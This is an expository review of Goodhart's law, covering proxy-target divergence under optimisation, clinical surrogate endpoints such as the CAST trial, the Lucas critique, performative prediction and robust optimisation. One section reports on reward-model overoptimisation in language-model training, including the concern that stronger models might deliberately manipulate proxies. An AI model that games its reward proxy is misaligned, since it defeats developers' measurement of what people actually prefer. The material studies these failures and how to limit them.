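An option that scores 10 must have a very high target value, a very large discrepancy or some of each. The target almost never exceeds 5, whereas the heavy-tailed discrepancy exceeds 10 about once in 200 options. A score of 10 is therefore nearly all discrepancy, and because the discrepancy is unrelated to the target, the score is almost useless for estimating the target value. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of a thousand options will almost certainly get one that scores this high, and would do better with an option that scores 3.

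Someone using Bayes' rule would choose the option scoring 3, but only if they knew about the heavy tail. The tail is hard to detect from a modest sample because most of the evidence lies at scores of 1 or 2, where the two columns are fairly close.

If the target and the discrepancy between proxy and target both have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If only the target has a heavy tail, extreme proxy scores come mostly from the target, so the proxy remains a good guide.

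In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They define four outcomes that can occur as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score.

| Case | Correlation between proxy and target above the threshold | Average target above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
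| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The example with two normal curves is benign. Options above a very high threshold have nearly equal scores, so the score hardly helps to rank them, yet their average target value is still about half the threshold. The heavy-tailed example is weak, because the average target value returns to 0, which is no better than choosing at random. These labels describe behaviour in the limit, and they don't always match what people would call harm. Neth's search reduced true value from 6 to 4.25, but it would not count as strong, because the minimum true value was 0.

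El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find that the outcome is still benign if the two are jointly normal and the target varies more than the discrepancy. If the target varies less, the proxy can mislead even under weak optimisation. For example, if the target has a variance of 1, the discrepancy a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point on the proxy goes with an average fall of a quarter of a point in the target.

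They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be largest where the target is lowest. An exam would be like this if the students who knew least relied most on a leaked copy of the paper. The target in their example averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. With the discrepancy's scale set to 1, the average target above a high threshold m is approximately:

1 / m^(b−1)

A larger b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, the average target is about one ten-thousandth if b is 3 and about one millionth if b is 4. The lighter tail does more harm because a discrepancy that large requires a lower target.

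This reverses the result for independent discrepancies, but it compares the two tails at the same score, which fewer options reach when the tail is lighter. In this example, the share of options above the threshold is also about 1/m^(b−1), so the top ten-thousandth of options has an average target of about one ten-thousandth, whichever tail the discrepancy has. The lighter tail is therefore no worse for someone who compares a fixed number of options. The damage comes from the link between large discrepancies and low targets, which would be worth looking for even where extreme errors seem unlikely.

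### The comparison with overfitting

Overfitting in machine learning is an example of an early gain followed by a decline. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training data, which is a proxy for its error on new data. At first both errors fall, because the broad patterns in the training data also occur in new data. Once the model has learned those patterns, the training error can fall further only if the model fits chance details of that data, and the error on new data may start to rise.

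This helps to explain why a bad proxy can look successful for a while. A school under pressure to raise test scores may begin by teaching parts of the syllabus it had neglected, which improves both the scores and the pupils' education. Once these improvements run out, it can still raise scores by drilling pupils in the format of the questions. The comparison also suggests remedies from machine learning, such as stopping early, penalising extreme solutions and adding randomness. Unannounced tests, for instance, add randomness that makes cramming less worthwhile.

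The comparison is weaker where the proxy and the target are different kinds of thing. A model's training error and its error on new data are the same quantity measured on different samples, so collecting more data narrows the gap between them. But collecting more reading-test results won't make the test measure whether children enjoy books. Machine-learning researchers can also set aside data to estimate the error they care about, while a head teacher may have no comparable measure of education.

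Some remedies for overfitting transfer badly to institutions. A very large model often overfits less than a medium-sized one, but it would be reckless to conclude that a ministry with a poor proxy should pursue it with more power. Searching for a high proxy value also does not always lower the target. The example with two normal curves shows that selecting on error is not enough to lower it. The search must also do something else, such as sacrifice a feature the proxy omits or favour options with large discrepancies and low targets.

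### Measured curves

AI research provides some of the clearest measurements because researchers can build an artificial target and calculate its value exactly. AI developers often train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. They then optimise a language model to score highly on the reward model, using its scores as a proxy for human judgement.

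In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose, roughly as the square root of the language model's distance from its starting behaviour, and then fell. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this rise and fall became less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data.

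The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the system favours answers that were once rare. When a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, the conventional formula for the distance is:

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives a distance of 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192, so distance grows much more slowly than the number of answers.

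Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves, because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately and later ones might be. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at large distances for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model.

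Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in small artificial worlds, such as grids where an agent earns rewards for reaching certain squares. For each world they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, which they optimised with increasing strength. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, so a decline can be common without being inevitable. The figure is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because it depends on the worlds and proxies they chose and includes drops of any size.

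They explain the declines geometrically. Every way of behaving corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward increases steadily in one direction. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the target is y and the proxy is 2x + y, where x and y cannot fall below 0 and x + y cannot exceed 4. A search that starts at (0, 1) and takes the steepest route up the proxy reaches the boundary at (2, 2), which raises the target from 1 to 2. To increase the proxy further, the search has to follow the boundary to (4, 0), which raises the proxy from 6 to 8 but lowers the target from 2 to 0. Such a drop is more likely when the angle between the two rewards' directions is large. It is also more likely under stronger optimisation pressure, because the search meets more boundaries and each one turns it further from the proxy's direction.

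In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the extent to which more training data delays the point where optimising a proxy further starts to make answers worse. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of answers, N, at which choosing the one the proxy scored highest gave the highest average gold score.

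This peak rose with the number of comparisons, M, but very slowly. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the average gain over the starting system cannot exceed:

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the distance from the start and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. An optimiser can gain no more than the lead of the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal values grows slowly as their number increases, as in the table of winners. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit by only about 37 per cent.

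The experiments are stronger evidence for very slow growth than for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks and a log M curve explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small to separate them. Tests did favour √(log M) for the larger proxies when the preferences contained no random errors. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The overall pattern remained when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences. The setup was artificial, though, because the gold scores came from a model rather than people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model against the proxy.

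The theory explains why the gains stop, but not why they reverse. It includes an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its average true reward given the data. Scoring answers this way is another form of Smith and Winkler's correction. The chosen answers then deliver on average what the proxy predicts, however strongly it is optimised. But a trained reward model may be overconfident about unusual answers, and a strong search can then find the answers the model overrates most.

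### Stopping early and staying close to the start

Aouad and colleagues could find the peak of each curve because they had a gold score for every answer, which people usually don't have. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will break down, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They also consider it plausible that strong optimisation leads to the strong case by default. Most of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues showed no drop, but they used small artificial worlds, which are weak evidence about general-purpose AI.

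Partial knowledge of the target can be enough to stop before it declines. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, and the two-dimensional example shows what kind of knowledge helps. Along the boundary, the search moves at about 72 degrees to the proxy's direction. Moving this way is guaranteed not to reduce the target only if the target's direction lies within 18 degrees of the proxy's. Someone who can't be that sure should stop at (2, 2), though this means they also stop there when the proxy was good enough to continue.

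Another way to decide when to stop is to measure the target itself on a small sample. A company could ask experts to mark a few randomly chosen answers after each round of training, even if marking every answer would cost too much. These checks need to include the unusual answers that the search has begun to select, since a proxy may still be accurate on ordinary ones. The marks will also be noisy, so the round with the best marks will probably be a little worse than it looks.

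Developers can also penalise distance from the starting system instead of choosing when to stop. The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the allowed distance grow with log(pM), since any further movement goes beyond what the data can support. But p is a stylised quantity that developers can't look up, so the formula is only a rough guide to how the limit should change with the data.

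A penalty of this kind works poorly against heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when the reward has a heavy tail, some policy can combine an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small KL penalty and a low true reward. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, about one option in a million has a proxy score above 707. If a system chooses from those options one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by more than 7, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08. With a normal discrepancy, the same KL divergence could raise the average proxy score by at most 0.6. The penalty therefore does little to stop the system from pursuing high proxy scores that provide almost no information about the target.

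Limiting the distance K from the starting system can still limit the harm. If the target is normally distributed under the starting system, the argument that caps its average gain at √(2K) standard deviations caps its average loss at the same amount. At a distance of 0.08, the target's average can fall by no more than 0.4 standard deviations, however wrong the proxy is. This protection depends on disasters being as rare as the normal distribution implies. If the starting system causes a catastrophe one time in a million, moving the same distance could raise that to one time in a hundred.

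## What happens when people act on a proxy or a model

### Selecting a high value and producing one

Ripening makes a peach both redder and sweeter, so a shopper who picks the reddest peaches gets sweeter ones on average. Dyeing a peach red, however, does not make it sweeter. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal type of failure occurs when people change a proxy, as in dyeing the peach, and expect the same result as selecting by it.

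Suppose that ripeness varies across a crop with mean 0 and variance 1. Redness is the proxy and sweetness is the target. Each equals ripeness plus its own independent error with a variance of 0.25, and everything follows a normal distribution. Redness and sweetness then each have a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.8. With P for redness, T for sweetness and do( ) for a value that someone has set by intervention:

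E[T | P = m] = 0.8m

E[T | do(P = m)] = 0

The first line is the average sweetness of peaches that grew to a redness of m. The second is the average sweetness of ordinary peaches dyed to that redness. The result also depends on how people raise the proxy, as the table shows.

| How the peaches come to have a redness of m | Average sweetness |
|---|---|
| A shopper picks peaches that are already that red | 0.8m |
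| Someone dyes ordinary peaches | 0 |
| Someone uses a bitter dye that removes 0.3 units of sweetness per unit of redness added | −0.3m |
| A grower ripens ordinary peaches until their average redness is m | m |

Measuring more undyed peaches would pin down the correlation of 0.8 more exactly, but it would not reveal what any particular dye does.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent ventricular premature beats (extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers) were more likely to die suddenly. They had drugs that suppressed these beats but, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, did not know whether suppressing them reduced the risk of death.

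*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, Veeva's copy of the trial record, describes a trial that began enrolling patients at 27 clinical centres in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. The patients had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. They first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and only those whose premature beats a drug suppressed went on to the main trial. By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had gone on to it. The researchers then assigned them at random to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy, premature beats, in every patient being compared.

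The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide that April. The table combines the preliminary figures with the final count of deaths from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Both cover an average of ten months.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, preliminary | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
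| All deaths, preliminary | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the final figures, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs reduced a sign of dangerous arrhythmia but increased deaths from arrhythmia, and the researchers could not explain how. They kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too because of excess deaths.

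Premature beats were still a sound way to identify patients at risk, but a poor guide to whether the drugs helped. A doctor checking heart recordings would have seen only signs that the drugs were working. The preliminary report did not settle whether the drugs would also harm other kinds of patients.

### When a surrogate is valid

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a *surrogate endpoint*. Some had defined it as a measure well correlated with the outcome of interest, but Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter standard. If two treatments have the same effect on the true outcome, a valid test on the surrogate should not find a difference between them, and if their effects differ, the surrogate should be able to reveal the difference.

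He turned this into two main conditions that researchers can check against data. The surrogate must carry some information about the risk of the true outcome. And once the surrogate's history is known, knowing which treatment a patient received must add nothing:

risk(T | S, treatment) = risk(T | S)

Here S is the surrogate's history and T is the true outcome. Dyed peaches fail the second condition because, among peaches of redness m, the undyed ones have an average sweetness of 0.8m and the dyed ones have an average of 0. The heart drugs failed it too. If the risk of death had depended only on premature beats and had risen with them, fewer patients would have died on the drugs than on the placebo.

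A surrogate can be valid for some treatments but not others. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the treatments is toxic enough to kill patients, because that treatment then affects survival independently of its effect on the tumour.

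Defining a surrogate that satisfies the condition can be difficult even when the biology is fairly clear. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths when evaluating screening. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry hardly any risk of death, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of death no longer depends on whether she attended screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

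Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are not straightforward to verify, and that they match his original definition exactly only when the endpoints have two possible values. To show that treatment has no remaining effect on survival, researchers also need a trial large and long enough to measure survival well, and a surrogate is hardly necessary in such a trial. The effort is worthwhile only if the surrogate can then be used to test later treatments that work in the same way.

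In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate whose better values go with better outcomes, yet it makes outcomes worse. The heart drugs and the bitter dye are both examples. The paradox can also arise when the treatment has no side effects and raising the surrogate never harms anyone. Suppose that raising a marker by one point adds one point of health in half of patients and does nothing in the other half. A drug lowers the marker by one point in the first half and raises it by four points in the second. The average marker rises by 1.5 points, but average health falls by 0.5 points.

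### How often surrogates predict survival

Cancer trials that wait for survival data can take years, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants some drugs accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure and expects confirmatory trials later. A study of 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017 found that, after more than five years, 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had converted 63 per cent to regular approval (American Association for Cancer Research [AACR], 2024). In 14 of the 29 converted approvals, the drug had improved survival, and in half of those 14 it had also improved quality of life. Of the other 17 approvals, ten were withdrawn and seven were still unresolved (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society [RAPS], 2024).

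A drug without a proven survival benefit may still have one. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation study of cancer screening, notes that a trial may be too small or too short to detect an effect on deaths. The share of approved drugs with a proven survival benefit is therefore a lower bound on how often the surrogate was right.

Validation studies address the question more directly by comparing, across many trials, each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on survival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes a review of 15 such studies by the FDA for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation. For chronic diseases other than cancer, Emory University reports that 22 of 37 surrogates that may support drug approval had no published meta-analysis of their link with any clinical outcome.

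Even a fairly high correlation can leave it unclear whether a surrogate is reliable. The German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70 (*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, 2026). *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) tested the time until breast cancer progresses on a second line of treatment as a surrogate for overall survival. Across 15 trials the correlation was 0.71, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.89. There were too few trials to classify the surrogate as either highly reliable or invalid by the German standard.

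The correlation between trials is itself an imperfect proxy for validity. In the screening simulations, it could be far from 1 for a valid surrogate and statistically significant for an invalid one. Drugs can also bypass a surrogate in new ways, so a surrogate's good record with one class of drug is weak evidence that it will work for another.

### When people anticipate the policy

Firms and workers base their plans on what they expect a government to do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermined the standard way of using economic models to choose policies.

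Forecasters estimated a model's parameters from past data, then held them fixed while simulating different policies. But the parameters summarise people's decisions, and good decisions depend on what people expect. A policy that changes what they should expect will therefore change the parameters.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, a relationship in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. Many models of the time implied that a government could permanently buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Lucas worked with output, which tends to be high when unemployment is low. In his model, suppliers raise output when they believe that the price of their own product has risen relative to other prices. Each sees its own price at once but has to guess the general price level, so it may mistake general inflation for stronger demand for its product. Adding up all the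 suppliers gives:

output above trend = slope × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose output rises 0.5 per cent above trend for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. Inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and people expect 2 per cent. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend. An economist who plots output's deviation from trend against inflation in past years finds a stable line, 0.5 × inflation − 1, and concludes that steady 4 per cent inflation would keep output 1 per cent above trend. But once people expect 4 per cent, the line becomes 0.5 × inflation − 2, and output returns to trend.

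The slope can change as well. When a supplier's price is higher than expected, its best guess is that part of the surprise reflects its own market and the rest reflects general inflation. This is the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for noisy estimates. It gives:

slope = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

| Quantity | Does inflation policy change it? |
|---|---|
| β, how strongly suppliers respond to a relative price | Probably little, since it depends on technology and tastes |
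| τ², the variance of relative prices | Lucas saw no reason to expect a systematic change |
| σ², the variance of the general price level around what people expect | Yes, if policy makes demand more volatile |
| Average inflation, and so expected inflation | Yes, directly |

If τ² and σ² are equal, suppliers attribute half of a price surprise to their own market. If erratic policy triples σ², they attribute only a quarter to it, so each point of surprise inflation raises output half as much as before.

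Models that ignore expectations can also understate an effect. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment by assuming the credit was permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Firms hurry to invest while such a credit lasts, and he calculated that this made the effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He expected more realistic delays to reduce that figure, but thought the effect could still be several times the estimate.

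Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them after recent errors. He objected to treating this success as evidence that the models could predict the effects of untried policies. He thought that if people understood a policy rule in advance, economists could forecast their response by working out how they would revise their plans, but that economists could not do this for a series of surprise policy changes.

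Lucas's argument shows that parameters can move, but not how far they move in a given case. Keynesian economists looked for such shifts and questioned whether they explained the simultaneous rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Lucas's model also relies on some quantities staying constant. He called it reasonable to expect β to be stable, which is a judgement about suppliers that evidence could overturn.

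### Forecasts that change their own data

Publishing a forecast can be enough to change behaviour. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose house price estimates affect what houses sell for. The paper treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention that can change the outcomes the model predicts.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that arise when people act on it. The model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on those same data, so that retraining on them would leave it unchanged.

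Imagine a traffic service that forecasts the delay on a bridge. With no forecast the delay is 60 minutes, but every minute of forecast delay persuades enough drivers to go another way to cut it by half a minute:

actual delay = 60 − 0.5 × forecast delay

A forecast of 60 minutes produces a delay of 30. If the service retrains on that result and forecasts 30, the delay is 45, and further rounds give 37.5 and then 41.25. The forecasts settle at 40, the only forecast that matches the delay it produces. If each forecast minute removed 1.5 minutes of delay instead of 0.5, a forecast of 24 would be accurate, but retraining would not reach it. A forecast of 30 would give a delay of 15, and further rounds would give 37.5 and then 3.75, with the swings growing each time.

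Perdomo and colleagues proved conditions under which retraining converges to a stable model whose performative risk is nearly as low as possible. In the bridge example, retraining converges if a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the delay. A stable model is the best one for the data its own use produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. For instance, slightly exaggerated forecasts might have a lower average error if they kept traffic steadier.

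A stable forecast can also be bad for the people it concerns. Suppose lenders charge more to borrowers whom a model rates as risky, and the higher charges cause defaults. If forecasting a 10 per cent default rate leads 10 per cent of borrowers to default, and forecasting 40 per cent leads 40 per cent to default, both forecasts are stable and come true, but the borrowers are far better off with the first. Economists including Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find such predictions efficiently, but warns that they are not always desirable.

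People sometimes predict an outcome in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions medical predictions that doctors use to prevent the predicted illness. If a hospital uses a model to identify the patients most likely to fall and then stops them from falling, the model will look inaccurate on the next year's records. A model retrained on those records could rate these patients as low risk, and the hospital might then withdraw the help that prevented their falls.

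*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for stable points and recommends that institutions keep engaging with the effects of their models. That recommendation is vague as a method, but Lucas's argument gives it some support. The calculation for the bridge assumes that drivers always respond to a forecast in the same way. If they learn that other drivers also read the forecast, they may respond differently, which may change which forecast comes true.

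### Proxies that hold up under pressure

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid rat catchers for each dead rat and later offered the public one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the reward. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce what they call *proxy failure*.

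John and colleagues argue that when a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" by a proxy, this creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, even if nobody intends it to. A peahen that chooses mates by their displays is a regulator, as is the brain's dopamine system, which reinforces some habits over others. They stress that the failure is often partial, and that the proxy diverges only if nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure.

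That last condition makes the theory hard to refute, since some counterbalance can always explain why a proxy survives. The theory is more useful as a reason to look for the counterbalance before relying on a proxy. Similar pressure also does not prove that the cases share a single mechanism. Commentators in the same journal argued that two of the ecological examples, runaway sexual selection and the race between newborn marsupials to reach a teat, are not failures. Others pointed out that mental shortcuts also rely on proxies, but feedback does not cause them to fail, perhaps because both sides have the same goal.

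Whether to drop a flawed measure also depends on what would replace it. According to one commentary, people often defend objective metrics by arguing that subjective judgements are unjust. Abolishing an exam because schools teach to it, for example, might leave admissions to interviewers who favour pupils like themselves.

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) recommend using a varied and changing set of proxies. They observe that the brain has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, each a partial guide to evolutionary fitness, and that it does worse when it gets stuck on one, as in addiction. Neth's objection to multiple proxies still applies, because the proxies may all omit the same thing. Diversity helps most when the proxies have different faults, so that an action that exploits one proxy scores badly on another.

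Acting on a model can make it more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* recounts the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo's finding that the Black–Scholes–Merton model of option prices "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. Central banks' use of monetary aggregates made those measures less reliable, whereas traders' use of the model improved its fit to prices. But because traders took those prices from the model, the good fit is weak evidence that the prices were right.

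Other proxies remain reliable because they are hard to improve without improving the target. *Metastasis-free survival*, the time a patient lives without the cancer spreading to distant parts of the body, is one of the few cancer surrogates with good support. It counts deaths as well as metastases, so a drug that killed patients early would score badly, whereas a count of premature heartbeats could improve as patients died. According to *Meta-Analysis of Candidate Surrogate End Points in Advanced Prostate Cancer*, a working group found the measure to be a valid surrogate for survival in prostate cancer that has not yet spread, but advanced prostate cancer has no comparably validated surrogate.

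A proxy that stays close to the target may save researchers little time, as the screening simulations show for lung cancer. Diagnosis at an advanced stage is a reasonable proxy for death from the disease, because most advanced cases are fatal and most early ones are not, but death often follows soon after the diagnosis.

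## How optimised designs perform outside the conditions they were designed for

### Why an optimum has no margin

Suppose a factory has 100 machine hours a week and estimates that each unit takes 2 hours. An optimiser schedules 50 units, the most that fit, because it leaves hours unused only when using them would gain nothing. If each unit actually takes 1 per cent longer, that plan needs 101 hours. A manager who scheduled 48 units by feel might never notice the error.

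Spare capacity uses resources but earns no credit under the objective, like the unmentioned features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The same is true of performance under other conditions. If the objective is a wing's drag at one speed, low drag at any other speed counts for nothing. Optimised designs therefore tend to reach the limits of their constraints and to suit exactly the conditions specified. The optimizer's curse means that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, but a small error in the data or a change in conditions can stop an optimised design from working at all.

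In the factory, a 1 per cent error causes a 1 per cent overrun, which a little overtime would cover. In other designs, a small error has a far larger effect.

### Linear programs with slightly wrong data

A *linear program* maximises or minimises a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied how small errors in the data would affect the optimal solutions of 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems.

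*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines one constraint from PILOT4, an optimisation problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The constraint requires a total of at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, one term contributes about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly 23.4 before rounding. The subtracted terms have coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably describe equipment or forecasts that nobody knows to seven digits. If each coefficient is wrong by up to 0.1 per cent, the subtractions can grow by about 105, and the total then falls short by about 450 per cent of the required amount.

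That is the worst case, in which every error goes the wrong way. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the solution broke the constraint half the time, as one would expect of a solution exactly on the limit. In 18 per cent of trials it fell short by more than 150 per cent of the requirement. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, attribute the same figures to errors of 0.01 per cent, but the printed coefficients produce them only at 0.1 per cent.)

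For the whole collection, they treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equation or was a simple fraction, and as uncertain otherwise. They then applied errors of 0.01 per cent to the uncertain coefficients. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution violated some constraint by more than 50 per cent of its required value, and in 6 of those by more than 100 per cent. The worst violation, again in PILOT4, was 210,000 per cent.

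These percentages can exaggerate the practical damage because they measure each violation relative to the right-hand side of the constraint. A shortfall of 105 is about 4.5 times the right-hand side of 23.4, but only 0.1% of the 105,000 flowing in and out. The plan may still be usable if the constraint describes a stock that operators can top up, but not if it describes a safety limit. The coefficients alone don't show which of these it describes. The split between exact and uncertain coefficients is also a guess, though a sensible one.

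*Robust optimisation* requires a solution to satisfy the constraints for all data within a stated *uncertainty set*. Suppose a constraint is a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, and each coefficient aⱼ could be wrong by up to δⱼ. The robust version is:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ| ≤ b

The added terms are the margin, and they are largest for solutions that rely on huge quantities cancelling out, so the search now avoids those solutions. For the factory, if the hours per unit could be off by 1 per cent, the constraint becomes 2.02x ≤ 100 and planned output falls to 49.5 units.

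Protecting the NETLIB solutions against errors of 0.1 per cent worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent in every problem. Evidently some solutions away from the edge of the feasible region were almost as good, and optimising had excluded them for a tiny gain.

Protecting a design against errors can worsen its performance more than this. In the 2002 paper, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski design an antenna from 40 concentric rings by choosing how much to amplify each ring's signal. The antenna should have a sensitivity of 0.9 to 1 in a narrow range of directions and as little as possible in all others. The table gives the antenna's highest unwanted sensitivity, with ranges from 100 simulated antennas. Both robust designs are meant to withstand amplification errors of 0.1 per cent. One allows for every combination of such errors, and the other ignores very unlikely combinations.

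| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ignoring unlikely combinations | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust to every combination | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

Errors this small can have effects this large only if the amplifications are huge and nearly cancel, as in PILOT4. With exact amplifiers, the better robust design would be more than three times worse than the ordinary optimum. But the ordinary optimum's 0.018 was never attainable, because nobody can build amplifiers that exact.

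### Aerofoils tuned to one flight condition

In 1987 Mark Drela of MIT designed the DAE-11, an aerofoil (wing cross-section) for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He used traditional methods, adjusting the shape by hand and working backwards from the airflow he wanted. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes the results of trying to improve it with an optimiser.

Drela set the optimiser to minimise drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing of a given size produces at a given airspeed, and the aircraft would need values from about 1.0 to 1.5. With no limits on the shape, the aerofoil soon became too thin to build. After several attempts, Drela found workable limits on its thickness, edge angles and tendency to pitch nose-down. The optimiser then reduced drag by 13 per cent according to his text, or about 16 per cent according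 to the drag values he prints.

Almost all of the improvement was at the lift coefficient Drela had specified. On a slow wing like this one, the smooth airflow separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches, trapping a bubble of stagnant air that adds drag. The optimised shape had a small bump that filled the bubble, but the bubble moves as the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift coefficients, the air separated off the bump and formed an even larger bubble. At higher ones, the flow became turbulent too early, which increased friction and soon led to a stall. The more freedom Drela gave the optimiser to vary the shape, the narrower the range of improvement became, until the optimised aerofoil was worse in practice than the one he had started with.

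Minimising the average drag at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5, produced an aerofoil with two bumps that was still inferior to the DAE-11, though less so. Drela then used six values from 0.8 to 1.6, a little beyond the expected range at both ends. The resulting aerofoil had six bumps, one for each condition, with small drag penalties between those conditions. It seemed slightly better than the DAE-11 at lower lift coefficients, but its curves would have been hard to make with the methods used to build human-powered aircraft.

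An aerofoil with enough adjustable features can overfit the flight conditions it was optimised for, just as a model can overfit its data points. It may suit six conditions and do worse at a seventh. Drela concluded that the number of conditions must grow roughly in proportion to the number of design parameters, and each added condition requires more computation. Designers can instead restrict the shape, for example by limiting its curvature, but may then exclude a much better design.

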